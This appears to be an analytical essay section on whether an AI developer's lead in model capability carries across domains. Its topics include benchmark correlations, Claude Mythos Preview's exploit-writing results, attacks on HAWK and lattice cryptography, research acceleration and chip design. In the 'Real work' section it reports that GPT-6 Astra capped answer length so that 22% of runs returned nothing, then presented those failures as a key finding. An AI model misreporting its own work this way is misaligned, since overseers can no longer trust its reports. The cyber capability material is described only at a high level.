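Another way to look for a general ability is principal component analysis. It treats each model as a point whose coordinates are its benchmark scores. The method finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each direction corresponds to a weighted sum of the benchmark scores. If scores on different benchmarks were unrelated, no direction would stand out.

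The leading AI model does lead in many domains at once. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Epoch AI found that the main direction of variation in models' benchmark scores accounts for about half of the total. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. A model's score in this direction is therefore close to a plain average of its benchmark scores, and Epoch calls it general capability.

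The next direction was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but poor at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. Epoch's analyst could not name this combination until a colleague looked at the list and said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

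Epoch considers two explanations for the large main component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch's analyst takes "Claudiness" as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In that world, an insider's lead covers only the abilities the company has paid to improve, though these may still span a very wide range.

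*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts how psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. Charles Spearman proposed a single general intelligence in 1904 to explain why scores on different tests correlate. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the scores would also correlate if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities. If a mind consists of a great many independent, equally important skills, and each test uses a random 70% of them, any two tests will have about 70% of their skills in common. The correlation between their scores will then be about 0.7, roughly what Epoch found, even with no general ability. The correlations therefore can't settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, although they do show that the same models have tended to do best in different fields.

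### Models of the same age

When a sample includes many pairs of old and much newer AI models, scores on different benchmarks will correlate highly whether or not ability is general, because the newer models do better on almost any test. One benchmark in Epoch's comparison, for example, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch warns of this problem. Rankings may differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

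David Krakauer, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Among the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, a single factor, which he calls G, accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in tests of people. To try to remove the effect of time, he then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed only how far each model scored above or below it. The share due to G fell to 77%, but the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71. So a model that scores above the trend on one benchmark tends to do so on others. Differences in spending probably explain part of this, because the sample mixes expensive flagship models with weaker ones from the same months.

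Krakauer also looked at shorter periods, using four benchmarks. G accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 80% among seven models from the following six months. It accounted for 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers began to release models that reason at length before they answer. He sees this decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialized. He may be right, but with only four models, G must account for at least a third of the variation whatever their scores are, and chance will usually push its share higher.

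His evidence for specialization is also weaker than it looks. When he subtracted G from the scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He interprets this as specialization hidden beneath the general factor. But G is nearly an average of the five scores, so each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark requires negative ones elsewhere. With five benchmarks, the average correlation has to be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like. The benchmark groupings are more informative. Competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic grouped with writing code.

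Someone who uses a model six months before the public can is ahead on everything that improves in those six months, so the trend over time, which a statistician would treat as a nuisance, is part of an insider's advantage. Krakauer's fitted lines rise by 9 percentage points a year on a test of general knowledge and by 34 points a year on competition mathematics, so a six-month lead is 4 or 5 points on the first and 17 on the second. An insider's lead over the public is therefore broad but uneven. A lead over another company's newest model is likely to cover fewer domains, because the two models are about the same age and differ mostly in what their makers worked on.

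### How far a lead carries over

Suppose that scores in each domain follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the correlation between any two domains is 0.7. (For normally distributed scores, Epoch's rank correlation of 0.68 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of almost exactly 0.7.) If a model scores two standard deviations above average in programming, the best guess for its law score is 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 standard deviations above average. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average.) Its actual law score will vary around that guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.7. The model is therefore almost certain to be better than average at law, but it has only about a one-in-five chance of being at least two standard deviations above average there too.

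But an insider competes with particular rivals, and they may be far better than average. If one model is ahead of another in programming, its expected lead in law is 0.7 times as large. The spread around that expected lead is now about 1.0, because both models' law scores are uncertain. The table gives the chance that the leader in one domain is also ahead of the same rival in another. The right-hand column uses a correlation of 0.4, close to the average of 0.43 among the four newest models in Krakauer's data.

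| Lead in one domain, in standard deviations | Chance of leading in another, correlation 0.7 | Chance of leading in another, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 53% |
| 1 | 76% | 62% |
| 2 | 92% | 73% |

A narrow lead hardly carries over at all. A large one usually does, especially if the correlation is high.

The leads among the best public models in autumn 2026 were narrow. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On this scale, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, which came out about 14 months later, so two points amount to about six weeks of progress at that pace. The order depended on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Epoch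 had named much the same division of strengths "Claudiness" a year before. By October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which shared first place.

A company's own account can make its model's lead look broader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as a leader in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. It also reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark, so no model can score much higher on that test.

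SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, designed a harder benchmark with 206 tasks in 11 commercially valuable fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, published in late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first at 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second at 16.4%, but called Astra bad at software engineering. Gemini 4 Neon ranked sixth overall but first in biology, which Kan and colleagues think is mainly because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refuse more biology tasks on safety grounds. An insider using a version without those restrictions might see a different ranking.

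### Where Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the clearest case of a broad gain in capability that produced a lead in one domain. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model, its best yet at coding and at carrying out long tasks, and calls its strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability".

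The explanation is plausible. To repair a complicated program, a model has to work out what the code does, notice where that differs from what the programmer intended, and predict the effect of a change. An attacker needs the same skills to find and exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview was also substantially better than the company's earlier models at software engineering, reasoning, computer use, office work and helping with research.

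Anthropic has not published an experiment that isolates the cause of Mythos Preview's hacking skill. A direct test would be to train a similar model without any material on computer security and see how much of the skill remained. Programming and hacking are also closely related, so the case is weak evidence that a gain in coding would bring a similar gain in persuasion or military planning. Anthropic's assessment of weapons risks is another reason for caution. The company found the model more capable than its predecessors in chemistry and biology, but judged the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be much the same as before. It changed its release plans because of the model's abilities in one domain, computer security.

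If Anthropic is right about Mythos, a company that works on coding can gain a lead in cyber operations as a by-product, and its staff will be the first to know. The holder of a single-domain secret could hardly have gained a second lead this way. A better recipe for glass never helped anyone read enemy messages.

### Real work

Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, so the general factor may partly reflect skill at such tasks. Epoch tried to avoid this problem by testing models on its own staff's work, which included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Its researchers graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

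In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported on a November round with newer versions of both models and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index. The sample is small, with only a handful of tasks from a single research organization, but it shows that a model can lead on a general index and still fall short of what an employer needs.

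In the October round, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues note that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. An insider with a broad lead in ability might therefore have no practical lead in domains where the work has to be entirely right and nobody on the team can check it.

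The gap between models is wide on some kinds of real work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how models did on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of the projects, against 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The size of the gap may depend on the task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. If he is right, the best model gives its users an edge mainly in domains where such tasks decide the outcome.

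### Easy questions and hard ones

Different tasks are hard for people and for models, so a model's lead over other models is a poor guide to its lead over people. Most people score almost perfectly on certain visual and abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. Because no single index can rank both fairly, a group of researchers rebuilt Epoch's index in August 2026 with four scores for each model and for several levels of human skill, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. The best models were ahead of every human group in science and roughly level with skilled generalists on practical tasks, but human experts were still ahead on the puzzles.

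The four-score version predicted held-out results much better than a single score did, but it was based on only 6% of the possible scores. The calculation also gave different sets of axes on different runs until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The analysis is also already dated, since GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer puzzle test, suggests that much of the human lead on puzzles may already be gone.

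Frontier models still fail at some very simple tasks. They have helped mathematicians make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, yet several of them fail when asked how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such simple questions. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

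These percentages are a poor measure of how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers accepted a question only if at least one of five models had gotten it wrong at least once in four tries. But they show that even the best systems still fail in this way, and that the failures are concentrated in one area. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy, points to consistent weaknesses in the same area.

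If every model shares a weakness, the leader keeps its advantage over other models but may still lose to people or to programs built for one job. For example, the company with the best model might read satellite pictures better than every other AI company but worse than a government with a team of trained analysts.

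## How large is the advantage in cyber operations and engineering?

Software can be tested directly, whereas somebody has to judge whether a model has read a satellite picture correctly. If a model writes a program to break into a test computer, engineers can see whether it gets in. They can also run new code to see whether it is faster than the old code, and a proof-checking program can go through a mathematical argument line by line. Arenas like these have high conversion, because a better model leads quickly to better results.

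When answers are easy to check, a user can have a model make many attempts and keep only the good ones. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 tries and more than 99% for 500. But the check has to be reliable. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, 1,000 tries will yield about 10 right answers mixed with 50 wrong ones, and a person has to sort them. If it wrongly accepts only one bad answer in 1,000, there will be about one wrong answer among the 10 right ones. Developers can also use the same checks to train the model.

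Trial and error is quick and low-risk only on one's own machines. An attacker who fails on someone else's network may set off an alarm, and a mistake in a chip can cause months of delay once a factory has made the chip.

### Theorems that a computer can check

Mathematics has the most thorough checks. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the author. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced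 me near the finish line." Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve this problem, so the proof is strong evidence of what people inside an AI company can do with models the public doesn't have.

OpenAI openly uses unreleased models for mathematics. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. According to the announcement, quoted in Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026), about 10,000 agents produced the solution using a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Mathematicians dispute how OpenAI reached the solution and who deserves the credit.

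In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. A low success rate matters less when failures are easy to discard, but discarding them is harder without a computer check. Only about 45% of the papers came with checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), and OpenAI withdrew three papers after a day because of a sign error.

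Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true gives Anthropic no leverage over anyone, and the proof is public. These results show how capable the models are, but the same ability gives much more leverage when it is used to break into someone else's computer.

### Mythos Preview and its critics

An attack on software needs a flaw and an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner did not intend. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over other models is much clearer in writing exploits than in finding flaws.

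Exploits are also easier to measure, because researchers can give every model the same known flaws and count how many it can use. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported on three such tests for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. All the flaws in the two larger tests already had patches. One test, built largely at Carnegie Mellon University, used 41 flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and gave the top score if a model could run any code it chose in that engine. Another used 898 flaws in widely used software, with a two-hour limit for each and some standard defenses switched off. The third measured simulated theft from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency.

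Anthropic itself ran these tests on Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported independent results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In its simpler tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. But each task tests only one skill, and a real attack may take dozens of steps across several machines. The institute therefore built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", with 32 steps from the first look around to complete takeover. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

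| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome engine: flaws exploited to the highest level, out of 41 | 21 | 0 for every other model under the same conditions |
| Widely used software: flaws exploited, out of 898 | 157 | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Smart contracts: simulated theft | $35 million | $20 million for the next-best model tested |
| "The Last Ones": average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 |

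At three successes in ten, an attacker who could try ten times would have a 97% chance of taking over the network. But the simulated network had no active defenders and lacked many common security tools, and the model was not penalized for triggering alerts. If defenders responded to the first alarm, an attacker might get only one try. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but that its tests could not show whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It also found that the model was still improving when it reached the limit on computation spending, so the scores partly reflect that limit.

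Skeptics objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, did about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI examined the question in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by combining about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

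The skeptics had some evidence for their view. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, from before the end of its training, and GPT-5.5 was very close to that version. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, but several of the older benchmarks were too easy to show the difference. It did show on another simulated network, "Cooling Tower". Mythos Preview could not complete it in the AI Security Institute's first round of tests, but according to Epoch AI, the April version later did so in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model has.

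The evidence on finding flaws is more impressive at first sight, but it partly reflects greater search effort. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, the roughly 50 organizations with early access had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws added to the public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and people who search that much harder will find more flaws with almost any good tool.

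The experience of curl, a data-transfer program built into a great many other products, suggests that older tools were already good. Its maintainers had used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview arrived. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it went deeper than its predecessors. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even small models with public weights could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, though recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that AI had done a year's worth of its break-in testing in under three weeks, but it partly credited OpenAI's models.

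Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, so people have far fewer false alarms to sort through.

This lead was probably short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June. On August 7, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. Anthropic's next model in the series, Mythos 5, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. These tests also don't measure what insiders could gain from an attack, because a company that broke into a rival's network would be committing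 a crime. Insiders at a government agency with legal authority to attack foreign networks would face fewer obstacles.

### Weaknesses in codes

Most software flaws are mistakes in one program. But a weakness in an encryption method affects every program that relies on the method, so whoever finds one could hold a secret as valuable as Ultra.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that company researchers had found by July using Mythos Preview. One was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real version uses. The other was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. It cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million (The Hacker News, 2026). The larger versions remained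 impractical to attack, and neither discovery affected a system in use.

HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, according to Qtonic Quantum. Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, with several agents working together.

Four months later, an internal Claude model found a result with wider implications, a way for a quantum computer to exploit the algebraic structure of certain lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. Many new encryption methods rely on the difficulty of certain problems about them, such as finding a very short distance between two points. Two of the main US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices built from blocks with this extra structure, which makes them more efficient but gives an attacker more to exploit.

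The new algorithm is quasi-polynomial, which means that the number of steps it takes grows much more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a fixed number of blocks, the number of steps grows roughly as n^(c log n), where n is the size of each block and c is a constant. If c is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises this figure from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

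The two standards are still safe, because their stronger versions use more blocks rather than larger ones, and the attack needs enormously more computation as the number of blocks grows. A panel of outside cryptographers explained this in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, and that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Ryan (2026) likewise wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

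The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, but it is an open question whether the improvements will make it practical. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources needed for extra blocks. Anthropic said its "long-term confidence" in the two standards had fallen. The panel still recommended continuing the move to them, because quantum computers could break older methods with far fewer resources.

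For now, the discovery does not let anyone read other people's messages. It is better evidence of what may come, because the HAWK attack and the lattice algorithm both came from work that specialists had good reason to do but had not done.

### The same skill in defense

A defender who finds a flaw can patch it before anyone exploits it. Many of the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview also used the model to write patches and to check new programs before release. But an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, and Anthropic said in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

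Formal verification gives defenders a better position. Engineers prove that a program has a certain property whatever input it receives, rather than looking for flaws one at a time, and a computer checks the proof. This has historically been extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to repair bugs it found.

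Proofs for one RISC-V library show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not rule out failures on larger inputs or other kinds of failure. Within those limits, an attacker with a better model gains nothing, because no such flaw is left to find.

The lattice work helped defenders too. Some of its results strengthen the theoretical case for encryption based on lattices without the extra structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also counted Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on this kind of encryption as meaningful evidence that it is secure.

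Defensive work benefits whoever uses the software the model works on. Anthropic and Theorem chose open-source libraries, so everyone who uses those libraries benefits. A company that verified only its own systems would become harder to attack while its rivals stayed vulnerable, which would give it leverage even if it never attacked them.

### Agent hours and lines of code

The most valuable thing an AI company can build with an unreleased model may be the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much the company's researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the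 heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

These figures all measure inputs. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing of value, while a human researcher would notice the lack of progress sooner. OpenAI's figures on results are more modest. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than when it began counting in January 2025. Perhaps the most convincing evidence that agents help is that fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding help sessions. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than usage, because the work that agents cannot do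 will take up more of people's time.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor to its code added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked out what this might imply for research. In his simplest calculation, a researcher's output is C^β × R^(1−β), where C is the amount of code, R is the amount of everything else the researcher does, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If β is one half and R stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

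This result depends little on how easily code can replace other research work. If the other work strictly limited output, researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code. The amount of code increased eightfold, which suggests that the other work does not strictly limit output.

The amount of code is a weak measure of research output. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote, by a rough estimate, 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer than it needs to be to the same extent, the increase in research output falls to a factor of about 2. Researchers also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, and some may do it for fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

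Progress in AI also requires computing power for experiments. Kwa cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that overall research speed might grow as the 0.55th power of the speed-up in labor if computing power stays the same. By that formula, 2.8 times the output per researcher makes research only about 1.8 times as fast. After three steps, an eightfold increase in code thus becomes less than a doubling of research speed. Anthropic's own estimate in April was also "well short of" a doubling.

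### Has progress actually sped up?

METR tried to measure the outcome directly by having staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interview employees and study internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not surprise its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the published evidence, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's general index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

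METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From this, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress had been about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

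Outsiders cannot examine much of the case for these numbers, because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The estimate of AI's share is particularly hard to judge because METR's reasons for it were also redacted, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the full version either. METR separately reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

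Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found an acceleration relative to the trend since 2023 and attributed it mainly to models that reason at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. They were already common for much of METR's comparison period, so they don't easily explain a further doubling after October 2025. A different change in training methods might explain it, and METR thinks factors besides AI probably contributed when the acceleration began.

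Estimates of how much faster individual researchers work vary even more. Cotra argued that if progress has doubled, researchers must be far more than twice as productive. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total. If labor and experiments contribute equally to finding those methods, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because the easy discoveries are made first, she estimated that the speedup needed today is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold. Under Greenblatt's formula, however, a 3.5-fold speedup is enough to double progress. Self-reports are unreliable here too. In METR's earlier trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

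Outsiders who judge an AI company by the models it sells may underestimate how quickly it is advancing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent, wrote in September that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and that some products would come out six months early because of it. Liberty, who quotes him, takes this as evidence that AI companies work with technology slightly before everyone else does. Sottiaux had a reason to praise a model his company had just begun to sell, but outsiders can at least check a launch date.

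METR's figure and Sottiaux's six months both compare a company with its own past or plans, so they don't measure its lead over a rival. If Anthropic and OpenAI have sped up by the same amount, they have gained on everyone else but not on each other.

### A chip in nine months

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is working hardware that outsiders have tested. It runs trained models rather than training them. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the team took nine months from the initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. AI helped the team compare possible designs, test them faster and improve the circuits that do arithmetic. Tom's Hardware reports that designing such a chip from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years.

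On three publicly available models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as the systems OpenAI compared it with. SemiAnalysis found that the chip beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip the firm had been able to test on several leading open models, which is unusual for a first attempt. It is less certain that AI explains the short schedule, which SemiAnalysis took as proof that AI speeds up chip design. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's partner Broadcom routinely reuses parts of its earlier chips to save time, and nobody outside the project knows how much time AI and this reuse each saved.

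AI's contribution to programming the chip is easier to isolate because OpenAI compared AI-written code with human experts' code for the same job. For selected parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, though the whole model did not necessarily speed up by that much. Astra, which was not yet on sale, also helped the team get three models it had not originally planned for running well on the chip within two months.

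Earlier OpenAI models had helped with the design, so exclusive access may have done little to shorten the nine-month schedule. A rival using the public models of the time might have had similar help, but it would still have needed the engineers, a partner like Broadcom and a lot of money. Jalapeño will make OpenAI less dependent on its suppliers only once the chip is available in quantity. OpenAI planned to start installing it by the end of 2026 and to keep buying chips from Nvidia and others.

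### A source of new secrets

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. Between those dates, a small group of people knew that a respected signature method was much weaker than everyone else thought. This was a traditional single-domain secret, and it might have been very valuable if HAWK had been widely used. It lost all its value when the designers withdrew the method 17 hours after publication.

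A Murano glassmaker whose recipe leaked had no way to produce another as good, but Anthropic still had the model that had found the attack, and by November another Claude model had produced the lattice algorithm. Each of the thousands of software flaws that Mythos Preview found was also a small secret until someone disclosed or repaired it. The improvements that AI makes to AI research are secrets too. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

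A developer whose model can produce new secrets has less need to protect any one of them and more need to keep its model ahead of rivals' models. A rival with a comparable model can find the same flaws, or different ones in the same system. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve, had already led to separate attacks on structured lattices. These attacks need no quantum computer, but they are only slightly faster than exponential.

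The lattice result was also a poorly kept secret. Anthropic had shared it with several cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publishing. Shortly before publication, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the paper's title, a string of characters that hid the title but would let him prove later that he had known it. Michael DeBono then used Gemini and Claude Fable to guess titles until one matched the hash, as Aaronson recounts in the post that Tsai quotes.

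## How large is the advantage in finance, persuasion and strategy?

Turning a capability into an advantage is harder in finance, persuasion and strategy than in cyber operations because other people decide so much of the result. A cryptographer who attacks a cipher can tell whether the attack worked by checking whether it recovered the key. A trader who buys a share has to wait to see what other people will pay for it. A campaign needs voters to change their minds, and a government in a negotiation needs the other side to give something up.

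Competitors adapt. Traders copy a profitable strategy until the profit disappears, and a party that loses ground to an effective message will answer it. Results are also an unreliable guide to the quality of a decision, since a bad trade can make money and a good campaign can lose an election.

Making many attempts and keeping the good ones works very well in mathematics. Noise makes this unreliable in finance, because a worthless trading strategy can do well on past prices by luck. A faster model will produce more such strategies, and the user may find out that they are worthless only by losing money.

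Outside researchers can test only the models they can get, so the experiments on trading, persuasion and strategy all used public models or versions tuned from them. None measures what an insider could do with an unreleased model, but they can show whether better public models get better results than worse ones. Where better public models don't get better results, there is less reason to expect much from an even better model.

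### Alpha and beta

A fund that rises 10% in a year when the whole market rises 10% has given no evidence of skill. Investors therefore split a return into parts. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and anyone can earn the return that comes from it by holding the market. Alpha is what remains on average, the return from skill. In the simplest version,

r − c = α + β(m − c) + luck,

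where r is the portfolio's return, m is the market's and c is the return on cash. In 2022, for example, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 18.6%. An investor with half her money in that fund and half in cash had a beta of 0.5 and lost about 9%. She did much better than the market without any skill at picking shares.

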